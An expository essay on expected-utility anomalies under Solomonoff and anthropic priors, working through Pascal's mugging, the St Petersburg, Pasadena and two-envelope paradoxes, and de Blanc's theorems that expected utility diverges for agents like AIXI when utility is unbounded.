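# Expected-Utility Anomalies under Anthropic and Solomonoff Priors

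## What goes into an expected-utility choice?

Expected utility theory is an account of how a rational agent should choose when it doesn't know what will happen. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the theory of how to pursue whatever goals one has.

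An agent that maximizes expected utility can make choices that look absurd if it uses certain unusual probabilities. Most of these cases involve two families of probability assignment. One goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed giving a starting probability to every world that a computer program could generate, with higher probabilities for those that simpler programs produce. The other comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist and find themselves where they do. It isn't obvious whether the problem lies in the probabilities, the values or the rule that combines them.

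### The parts, and an umbrella

The first part is a *prior*: the probabilities an agent assigns before taking its evidence into account. When evidence E arrives, the agent revises the probability of each hypothesis H by Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

A hypothesis becomes more probable when it made the evidence more likely than the agent's other hypotheses did on average, and less probable when it made the evidence less likely. The second part is a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The third is the rule that the agent chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

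Take the choice of whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk, an example from the companion entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Before looking outside, the walker gives rain a probability of 1/4. She rates the outcomes like this:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.25, and leaving it has 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so she should leave it. Then she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, which in her experience come before 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. Rain with clouds had a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and a dry day with clouds had 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Since these are equal, her probability of rain is now 1/2. The expected utilities become 6.5 for taking the umbrella and 5 for leaving it, so she should now take it.

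Suppose that going out without an umbrella also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious lung infection, which she rates at −20,000. That possibility lowers the option's expected utility by 20, more than everything else in the table could offset. Most people would find this sensible, and it is roughly why they buy insurance. But the calculation works the same way however small the probability is. A one-in-a-million chance of something rated at −20 million also contributes −20, and so does a one-in-10^31 chance of something rated at −2 × 10^32.

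### A prior over every computable world

Bayes's rule doesn't specify how to choose the prior. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points out that the usual advice, to use one's own prior beliefs or something neutral if one has none, is too vague to determine one. Even treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different priors depending on how one divides them up. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. One could treat every possible number of black draws as equally likely, or every possible sequence of colours. About 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black draws and only one contains none, so the second choice makes a near-even split overwhelmingly probable, while the first doesn't favour it. If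 there are infinitely many separate hypotheses, they can't all get equal shares of probability, because each share would have to be zero.

Solomonoff's alternative is to weight hypotheses by simplicity. For this he needed a measure of simplicity, and the one he used now carries the name of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at it independently. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

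K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but the random number has no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less all of its digits. The length of the description matters, not the size of the thing described. For example, a program that prints a million 9s is hardly longer than one that prints a thousand.

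The *universal prior* covers every computable hypothesis and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 100-bit program gets 2^-100, about 8 in 10^31, and a 110-bit program gets 1/1,024 of that. No computable hypothesis gets zero, so evidence can in principle make any of them credible. A program's weight equals the chance that fair coin tosses, one per bit, spell it out. In the standard set-up, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so a single run of tosses can spell out at most one program, and the weights can't add up to more than 1.

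Evidence can overcome a prior weight as small as 2^-100. A hundred independent observations, each twice as likely under the 100-bit hypothesis as under its rival, multiply its odds by 2^100 and so cancel the initial penalty.

The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the programming language, but the effect is limited. Anyone with a program in language A can run it in language B by putting an interpreter for A in front of it. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, no object is more than 200 bits more complex in B than in A, however long or complicated the object is. With an interpreter in the other direction too, the two measures of complexity differ by at most a constant. That is why people who work with very long strings of data tend not to worry about the choice of language.

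The constant is less innocent than it sounds, though. Constants that add to complexities multiply weights, and 200 bits is a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string one can construct a universal machine on which that string has a complexity of 1. They rule such machines out by assuming a "natural" one with no built-in bias of this kind, and admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. (Whether the constant stays harmless for an agent that acts on the prior, and doesn't merely predict with it, is a separate matter.)

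### Why the probabilities leak

The universal prior is a *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than one. It can fall short because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose the programs whose output begins with 01 have a combined weight of 0.10. Those that print 0 next have a weight of 0.05, and those that print 1 next have a weight of 0.03. The remaining 0.02 belongs to programs that never print a third symbol. In a probability distribution, the weights of the two continuations would add up to 0.10.

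No general procedure can filter out the stalling programs, since that would mean solving Turing's halting problem. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives a further reason to keep them. If a computer could list all the well-behaved computable probability distributions, one could use the list to build another that differs from every entry, a contradiction. Including the leaky distributions makes a complete list possible, and a weighted mixture of everything on it also belongs to the class. That mixture is a universal prior. There is one for each universal machine, and all are equal up to a multiplicative constant. No program can compute a universal prior's values exactly; it can only produce better and better lower bounds, without ever showing how close they are.

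People take the Solomonoff prior seriously mainly because it predicts so well in theory. Suppose a 100-bit program generates everything an observer will ever see. We can measure the prior's error at each step as one minus the probability it gives the correct next symbol. Hutter shows that these errors, summed over the infinite future, come to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. So after enough data the predictions are nearly perfect, even if the observer never knows which program is running. He also proves that decisions based on a mixture of this kind lose little compared with decisions based on the truth. But that proof assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover an agent whose utility has no upper limit.

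The theoretical agent that runs on this prior is AIXI. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines it by taking ordinary sequential decision theory and replacing the true probabilities, which a real agent doesn't know, with universal ones. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its utility function is the sum of these rewards, and it picks the action with the highest expected total of future reward, averaging over all the computable environments that fit its history. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build one, and Hutter notes that it is hard to prove in exactly what sense it is optimal. It still shows what an expected-utility maximiser with a universal prior would do if computing power were unlimited.

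### Finding yourself among the observers

Someone can know a great deal about the world and still not know which person in it they are. Anthropic principles supply probabilities for this kind of uncertainty. The clearest illustration is a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001).

In the Incubator thought experiment, the world consists of a mindless machine and a dungeon with a hundred cells, numbered on the outside. The machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops. On heads it creates one more person in each of the other ninety-nine cells. You wake up in a cell, knowing all this but unable to see your number. How likely is it that the coin fell heads? How likely is it once you step outside and find that you were in cell 1?

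The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in your *reference class*, the set of observers from which you count yourself as a random sample. On SSA, waking up reveals nothing about the coin, since somebody was going to wake up either way, so heads stays at 1/2. The cell number is another matter. If the coin fell heads, you are one of a hundred people and had a 1/100 chance of being in cell 1. If it fell tails, you were certain to be there. Bayes's rule then gives

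P(heads | cell 1) = (1/2 × 1/100) / (1/2 × 1/100 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/101

so you should now be about 99% sure of tails.

The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) gives a hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if it were true. Heads means a hundred times as many observers as tails, so before you know your cell, the odds of heads are 100 to 1, a probability of 100/101. Learning that you are in cell 1 favours tails by a factor of 100, which brings the probability of heads back to 1/2.

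These differences affect choices. Suppose a ticket is worth 101 units of utility if the coin fell heads and nothing otherwise. In the dark cell, an agent who uses SSA should value it at 50.5 and an agent who uses SIA at 100. Once they know they are in cell 1, the values are 1 and 50.5. Both agents care about the same things and maximise expected utility in the same way, so their valuations differ only because they have different priors over who they might be.

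Bostrom defends SSA with a simpler dungeon example, in which ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. If every prisoner bets on blue, as SSA recommends, 90% of them win. He sets SIA aside, though several of the critics he cites prefer it. For the sake of argument, he includes all intelligent observers in the reference class, but he allows that this may be too broad.

### Causing and indicating

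The probability of an outcome usually depends on which option the agent takes, so the rule of maximising expected utility must specify what kind of dependence counts. *Causal decision theory* weighs what an act would cause, while *evidential decision theory* weighs what the act would indicate, whether or not the act causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise explains that causal theorists require the dependence to be causal, not merely evidential.

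The two usually agree, but they disagree in a case that the philosopher Stern calls Big Tobacco's Dream. In this world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and the whole correlation between them comes from a gene that produces both a taste for smoking and a high risk of cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to you, cancer is worth −1,000, and you don't know whether you have the gene. Suppose also that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer.

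An evidential theorist uses those percentages to calculate an expected utility of 10 − 200 = −190 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, and concludes that you should abstain. A causal theorist replies that you either have the gene or you don't, and a cigarette can't change that. If your overall chance of cancer is 10%, it is 10% whatever you do, so smoking comes to −90 and abstaining to −100. Smoking comes out 10 ahead whatever the overall chance is. Both theorists agree that abstaining is good news about your genes, but the causal theorist objects that it gives up the benefit of smoking without lowering your risk of cancer.

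### What counts as an anomaly

From here on, an *anomaly* means a recommendation that follows validly from a prior, a utility function and the rule of maximising expected utility, but that almost nobody would accept, even after hearing it explained. A recommendation that results from a mistake in the agent's sums is not an anomaly, because it doesn't follow. Many correct results about probability look wrong only until somebody explains them, and these aren't anomalies either. The 1/101 in the Incubator may well be one of them. The best-known anomaly is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous finite payoff decides what an agent does.

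Since the reasoning is valid, anyone who rejects the recommendation has to give up something that went into it, and the anomaly alone doesn't show what. Bostrom derives several results from SSA that he calls deeply counterintuitive. He suggests that there may be a better version of SSA, which puts the fault in the prior. He doesn't dispute the derivations or propose a new rule of choice.

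## How does Pascal's mugging work on a simplicity prior?

The universal prior penalises a hypothesis for the length of its program, but not for how long the program runs, how much memory it uses or how many people live in the world it generates. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, pointed out that this may expose an agent to a finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that you should bet on God because the reward would be infinite.

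In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for five dollars. He says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from "outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to whatever is running it.

The arrows are a notation that Donald Knuth introduced for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

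3↑3 = 3^3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe, about 10^80, has 81. We can build 3↑↑↑↑3 by starting with 3 and repeatedly replacing the current number, n, with a tower of n threes. The first replacement gives about 7.6 trillion, and the second gives 3↑↑↑3. Reaching 3↑↑↑↑3 takes 3↑↑↑3 − 1 replacements.

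Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is far more complex than it sounds in English. It requires a computer outside our world that can run simulations of any finite size, and a link between that computer and the stranger. The story therefore gets a tiny probability, but not one small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that counts every life equally and maximises expected utility should therefore hand over the five dollars.

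Yudkowsky thought this was absurd and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution. He worried that an AI built to calculate these probabilities would act on the answer, whereas a person would dismiss the mugger.

### A promise from the Seventh Dimension

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, retells the problem with a promise instead of a threat and with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. This doesn't persuade Pascal, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

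The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can produce any finite amount of good by magic. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. How likely is it, the mugger asks, that he has the powers and will also deliver on any promise he makes, however extravagant? Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. He values happy days of life without any upper limit, and 10 livres are worth about one such day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of

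10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal admits that he can't see a flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over his wallet.

Pascal's mistake seems to have been naming one probability for every possible promise before hearing the offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to do this. At one point he instead gives the mugger a formula in which the probability of receiving x days of bliss is 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)). The expected gain, x times that probability, is always less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth a wallet. The mugger answers that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same, which lets the expected gain grow without limit. Pascal then replaces x with 2^x in his formula. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for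 the change is to keep the expected gain from growing without limit.

An agent with a universal prior can't choose the formula for its probabilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that anyone who can talk about 3↑↑↑↑3 people can just as well talk about a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. The reply was that the probability has to be calculated, and that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't give a number anywhere near that small.

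### How few bits a huge number needs

Three rules are enough to define every number that the arrows can express. Write up(a, n, b) for a, followed by n arrows, followed by b:

up(a, 1, b) = a^b

up(a, n, 1) = a

up(a, n, b) = up(a, n − 1, up(a, n, b − 1))

A program for 3↑↑↑↑3 needs only the rules for up-arrow notation and the inputs 3, 4 and 3. Going from four arrows to a thousand might add ten bits to the program, which would divide its prior weight by about a thousand but increase the number by more than any everyday comparison can convey.

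Most large numbers have no short description. The shortest program for a typical million-digit number is about 3.3 million bits long, which gives the number a weight of roughly one divided by its value. If a mugger threatened that many people, the penalty for describing the number would roughly cancel its size. The problem arises because a mugger can choose one of the rare numbers that are both enormous and simple to describe.

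Research on the busy beaver function shows that a very short program can specify an enormous number. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870. According to Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, BB(6) is greater than 2↑↑↑5, which is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The record six-state machine has twelve instructions, which fit on a single line in bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online collaboration that studies these machines. A compact code could store all twelve in under 60 bits.

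A harsher penalty on length wouldn't help either. As *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes, BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. So if a prior shrinks at any computable rate as programs get longer, the largest stakes that programs can describe eventually grow faster than the prior shrinks. To prevent this, the prior would have to depend on the stake as well as the length, which is the idea behind the leverage penalty.

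### A threat of 1,050 bits

Nobody can calculate the real complexity of the mugger's story, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose his threat adds 1,050 bits to the shortest description of the world as you have observed it: 1,000 for the powers and his connection to them, and 50 for the number. Relative to the ordinary world, the threat has a weight of 2^-1050, or about 10^-316. If you refuse to pay, the expected number of deaths is

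10^-316 × 3↑↑↑↑3

The first factor would matter little even if the threat replaced 3↑↑↑↑3 with a tower of four threes, a vastly smaller number with 3.6 trillion digits. Dividing it by 10^316 removes only 316 of those digits. The story would have to take about 12 trillion bits to describe, enough to fill a 1.5-terabyte disk, before the expected deaths fell to one.

Suppose the man claims the same powers but threatens only 1,000 people, a number that takes perhaps 10 bits to specify. His threat has a weight of 2^-1010, or about 10^-304, so the expected number of deaths is about 10^-301 and you keep your five dollars. The larger threat takes 40 more bits to specify, which makes it about a trillion times less probable, but it raises the number of people threatened from 1,000 to 3↑↑↑↑3.

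### The mugger is optional

The agent's prior gave the mugger's claim a positive weight before he made it. It also gives some weight to the hypothesis that 3↑↑↑↑3 people will die unless the agent puts on its left sock first, and some to the same hypothesis about the right sock. One commenter's example was that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause endless suffering in some world outside ours. An agent that takes all these possibilities into account will decide which sock to put on first based on which set has slightly more weight.

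That would be harmless if it affected only socks. But the same calculation covers whether to call the fire brigade when the house is burning. The loss of a house, or of everyone in the city, is tiny compared with even a minute imbalance between the remote hypotheses, so the ordinary effects of an act could only ever break a tie. (The prior contains infinitely many hypotheses of this kind, and whether their contributions add up to any definite total is a further problem.)

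This also weakens the reply that you should refuse to pay because paying will attract more muggers. An agent that pays whoever names a big enough number will certainly go broke, but that is a modest, finite loss and can't outweigh 10^-316 × 3↑↑↑↑3. Another commenter suggested counting the chance that an agent distracted by muggers will fail to deal with a genuine threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people. That loss would be big enough, but an agent that refuses for this reason is still basing its decision on a tiny probability of a vast loss.

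### Do opposite threats cancel?

The most natural reply is that the mugger might do the reverse of what he says and kill everyone because you paid. If that is just as likely, the two possibilities cancel, leaving only the loss of five dollars.

Let p be the probability that N people will die if you refuse and live if you pay, and let q be the probability that they'll die if you pay and live if you refuse. Possibilities in which your choice makes no difference to them drop out. If c is the value of the five dollars to you, measured in lives, then

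EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = (p − q) × N − c

The reply is right that the decision depends on the difference p − q rather than on p alone. But it works only if p and q are equal or differ by less than c/N, which for this N means they are practically equal. If the reverse hypothesis takes one more bit to describe, q is half of p, and the difference is still about 10^-316, to within a factor of ten or so. One commenter considers a difference of 2^(-googolplex), where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Even that is still too large, because a tower of only six threes exceeds 2^googolplex.

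If q happens to be the larger of the two, the agent refuses to pay. Most people would welcome the refusal but not the reason for it. The agent would still refuse if paying were the only way to save a real city.

Hiller and Hasan give the fullest defence of cancellation. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he kept his wallet. The mugger draws attention to a remote possibility that favours handing over the wallet and leaves out the matching ones that favour keeping it. On this view, Pascal may ignore a tiny probability when an equal and opposite one offsets it, but never just because it is tiny. He should still count the slight risk that a needless drive will worsen climate change, since he has no equally good reason to think that the drive will help.

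They also argue that the mugger's speech is evidence against him, because someone with unlimited powers would have little need for another person's wallet. Suppose one in a million beings with such powers would make this speech, compared with one in a thousand ordinary strangers. Hearing it then divides the odds that he has the powers by 1,000.

That second argument doesn't help with the difference, because it lowers q as well as p, since both depend on his having the powers. The case then depends on the claim that the two sides match, and here Hiller and Hasan say only that Pascal has no reason, given what he knows, to rate one side's total above the other's. Their stranger concedes that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. This seems a reasonable place for a human to stop, as nobody can tell a probability of 10^-316 from half of that by thinking about it. But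 for an agent with a universal prior, hypotheses have definite lengths, so p and q have definite values, and maximising expected utility doesn't allow it to ignore even a tiny difference.

One could choose a universal machine on which every program has a twin of the same length, with the effects of paying and refusing swapped. Before the agent had any experience, each program and its twin would cancel exactly. But an agent that has shopped before can rule out the twin of the ordinary world, in which shopkeepers chased customers who paid and thanked those who refused. A twin that fits the agent's memories has to begin the swap today, and specifying the date takes extra bits. People who make threats also upset the balance, because they carry them out more often after a refusal than after a payment. This mugger may be unlike other people, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if he differed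 from them by exactly the amount needed to restore the balance.

### What changes when the payoff is infinite

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies three distinct arguments in the passage of Pascal's *Pensées* headed "Infinite—nothing". In the best-known version, wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists. Multiplying that reward by any positive probability, however small, gives an infinite expected value, so wagering beats every option with a finite payoff.

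The infinite payoff makes the wager powerful but also hard to use, because a one-in-a-million chance of heaven has the same expected utility as a certainty of it, and so does tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. The calculation therefore can't rank one god above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, citing Martin, describes a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, and the calculation can't rule him out either. Yudkowsky thinks this disposes of the wager fairly easily, since infinities all look the same size and one can argue that they cancel.

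With a finite stake, unlike an infinite one, a hypothesis that is twice as probable counts for twice as much. Even if an opposing hypothesis is almost as probable, the difference in expected utility is still enormous, so the reply works less well against the mugging than against the wager. Rejecting infinite values as meaningless does not help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* discusses this as an objection to the wager, but the mugging does not need infinite values. Bostrom's Pascal says that he has come to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". To resist the mugger, Pascal would need something stronger, such as a bounded utility function or a rule for ignoring small probabilities.

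### A test for mugging-type reasoning

An argument has the structure of Pascal's mugging if it meets three conditions:

1. **Very small probability.** The agent would ignore the possibility if the stake were an ordinary one.
2. **A stake that outgrows it.** Raising the stake doesn't lower the probability in proportion, so a large enough stake always makes up for the improbability.
3. **A choice that turns on the product.** If the agent left this possibility out of its calculation, it would choose differently.

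A Pascal's mugging doesn't require magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. A large possible loss isn't enough to make a case a mugging. The walker without an umbrella faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious lung infection, which could decide what she did, but that probability isn't very small and the harm from a lung infection is limited. The bet on the Incubator's coin also fails the first two conditions, because its lowest probability was 1/101 and the ticket never paid more than 101.

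## When does expected utility stop giving an answer?

An agent with a universal prior has to add up the contributions of infinitely many hypotheses to expected utility, rather than compare one or two at a time as in the mugging, and an infinite sum may not have a value. Mathematicians found this problem in games with completely known odds long before anyone proposed a universal prior.

### A game worth any price

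In the St Petersburg game, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you win 2^n dollars. The expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows past every finite number, so an agent that values each dollar equally should pay any finite price to play once. But half of all games pay only $2, and three quarters pay no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every possible prize is finite. Whatever you win will therefore be less than the game's expected value, which is infinite.

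In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér pointed out that a rich person gets less out of an extra dollar than a poor one. If the value of money grows as its square root, for example, the game is worth about 2.41 units of utility, the same as $5.83 in cash. But raising the prizes brings the problem back. If heads on toss n pays 4^n dollars, that prize is worth 2^n units of utility, and the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + … again. Modern versions of the game therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility.

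The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because no bank could cover the prizes. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41. But Hájek and Smithson call the paradox contagious. If you think there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the bank can pay every prize, however large, the expectation is infinite again, as it is with a tiny chance of heaven in Pascal's wager.

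Expected utility can't rank two games that have the same infinite expectation, even when one is obviously better. Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, but both expectations are infinite. Colyvan suggests subtracting the St Petersburg prize from the Petrograd prize for each outcome, then taking the expectation of the differences, which is exactly 1 in Petrograd's favour.

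### A sum that depends on its order

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe a game with a worse defect. In their Pasadena game you again toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of tosses, n, you win 2^n/n units of utility, and if it takes an even number, you pay 2^n/n. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms come to ln 2, or about 0.69. If you take one positive term and then two negative ones, and carry on like that, you get

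1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = (ln 2)/2

or about 0.35, although you have used exactly the same terms. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity. By taking more from one supply or the other, you can steer the total to any number at all, and to plus or minus infinity.

One could insist on adding the terms in the order of the tosses, but Nover and Hájek ask why that order should matter. Suppose somebody writes each result and its pay-off on a separate card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't either.

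Kenny Easwaran has a better argument for ln 2. If you fix a large enough number of plays in advance, your average winnings will almost certainly be very close to ln 2. But this argument doesn't work for the Arroyo game, a variant described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which produces the same series but has no such long-run average.

The Pasadena game also leaves any option that might lead to it without an expected utility. Hájek and Smithson imagine somebody choosing between pizza and Chinese food who gives a tiny probability to ending up in a Pasadena game either way, so that neither dinner has an expected utility.

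### Two envelopes

One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and find an amount a. No proper probability distribution makes the other envelope equally likely to contain a/2 or 2a for every a, because it would have to give equal probability to infinitely many amounts. This is the standard reply to the argument that you should always switch, which assumes the two are equally likely and concludes that the other envelope is worth 1.25a on average.

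*The two-envelope paradox* (Broome, 1995) showed that this reply isn't enough, because under some proper priors switching still has the higher expected value whatever amount you find. In the best-known example, the smaller amount is 2^n dollars with probability 2^n/3^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The envelopes contain $1 and $2 with probability 1/3, $2 and $4 with probability 2/9, $4 and $8 with probability 4/27, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the prior is proper.

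Suppose you find a = 2^n dollars, and more than the minimum of $1. You are holding either the larger amount of the pair (a/2, a) or the smaller amount of the pair (a, 2a). Including the 1/2 for which envelope you picked, the probabilities are

larger of (a/2, a): 1/2 × 2^(n−1)/3^n

smaller of (a, 2a): 1/2 × 2^n/3^(n+1)

The second is 2/3 of the first, so the chances are 3/5 that the other envelope contains a/2 and 2/5 that it contains 2a. Its expected contents are

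3/5 × a/2 + 2/5 × 2a = 0.3a + 0.8a = 1.1a

If you find $1, the other envelope must contain $2, so you should switch. You should also switch if you find any other amount, and should even be willing to pay a small fee to do so. It seems to follow that you may as well switch before looking. But a friend who holds the other envelope can reason the same way, and you can't both be better off by switching.

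The example depends on an infinite mean. The expected value of the smaller amount is the sum of 2^n × 2^n/3^(n+1), and each term is 4/3 times the previous one. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) concludes that the mistake is inferring "switch without looking" from "switch whatever you find". This inference is sound when the expectations are finite. Here both unopened envelopes have an infinite expectation, so the average gain from switching would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. That explains why you shouldn't switch blind, but it is still just as strange that you would pay to switch after seeing any amount. Broome thought that nobody had satisfactorily solved the paradox.

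### De Blanc's theorems

The prizes in these games were chosen so that expected utility gives no answer. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that an agent with a prior over all computable worlds can face the same problem without specially chosen prizes. The agent's environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering an untried one, k. The expected utility of trying k is the sum, over every function f that the environment might be, of f's probability times the utility of f(k). De Blanc proved that, for a computable utility function, this sum converges only if the utility function is bounded.

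De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that, like AIXI, acts and receives a perception in every cycle, forever. An environment here is a function from the agent's actions so far to its next perception, and a policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action after every possible history. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every computable environment has a positive probability.
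2. These probabilities have a computable lower bound. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. There must be a computable function that takes the number of any program for an environment and returns a positive number no greater than that environment's probability.
3. Utility depends only on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
4. Utility is computably unbounded from above. However high the target, there is some finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility whatever comes afterwards, and a program can confirm the guarantee.

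The universal prior easily meets the second assumption. An n-bit program contributes 2^-n to the probability of its environment, and one can measure a program's length without running it, so 2^-n is a computable lower bound on that probability. The bound can be far smaller. De Blanc's example gives program number i the weight 2^-i. An n-bit program has a number around 2^n, so its weight is roughly 2^-(2^n).

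### Why the terms never die away

For a sum to converge, its terms must shrink towards zero. De Blanc proves that infinitely many of them are at least 1.

He starts with a relative of the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the programs numbered up to n outputs when given the input 0, ignoring those that never stop. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose instead that there were only finitely many such n. Then we could add a constant c to f and get a function that is always greater than B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program, number m, outputs f(m) + c. Because B(m) is the largest output of any program numbered up to m, it must be at least f(m) + c. But we chose c so that f(m) + c is greater than B(m), a contradiction.

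The next step turns each program into an environment. Environment n begins by reproducing everything the agent has perceived so far. Then it runs program n to get a number v, searches for a sequence of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least v, and feeds this sequence to the agent, followed by the same symbol forever. The fourth assumption ensures that the search succeeds. The checking program may loop forever on some candidates, so the search has to run it on all of them in parallel, a few steps at a time. If program n stops, the result is a computable environment, and a simple procedure computes its position in the list of programs.

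We can now compare the utilities with the probabilities. The second assumption provides a computable lower bound for the probability of each of these environments. Let r(n) be the largest value of 1 divided by this bound among the environments numbered up to n. Since r is computable, B(n) is greater than r(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these, let u be the program, numbered n or lower, whose output is B(n). Then

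probability of environment u ≥ 1/r(n)

utility of environment u ≥ B(n)

probability × utility ≥ B(n)/r(n) > 1

B(n) increases without limit, so these terms come from infinitely many different environments, and the sum can't converge.

The argument needs the busy beaver only for priors that penalize long programs very severely. A quicker argument works for the universal prior. A program that searches for a future worth at least m² needs about log₂ m bits to specify m, plus a fixed number for everything else. Its weight is therefore roughly proportional to 1/m, so its contribution to expected utility grows roughly in proportion to m.

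### Why evidence and caution don't help

Experience cannot rule out such peculiar environments, because each of them reproduces the agent's whole history and so gives that history a probability of 1. Bayes's rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence with certainty. Even after a billion years, infinitely many computable environments would match the agent's experience perfectly and then do something else.

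Choosing a sensible policy does not help either, because the environments in the proof deliver the same perceptions whatever the agent does. An agent that sits still forever therefore has the same infinitely many large terms in its expected utility as one that pays every mugger it meets.

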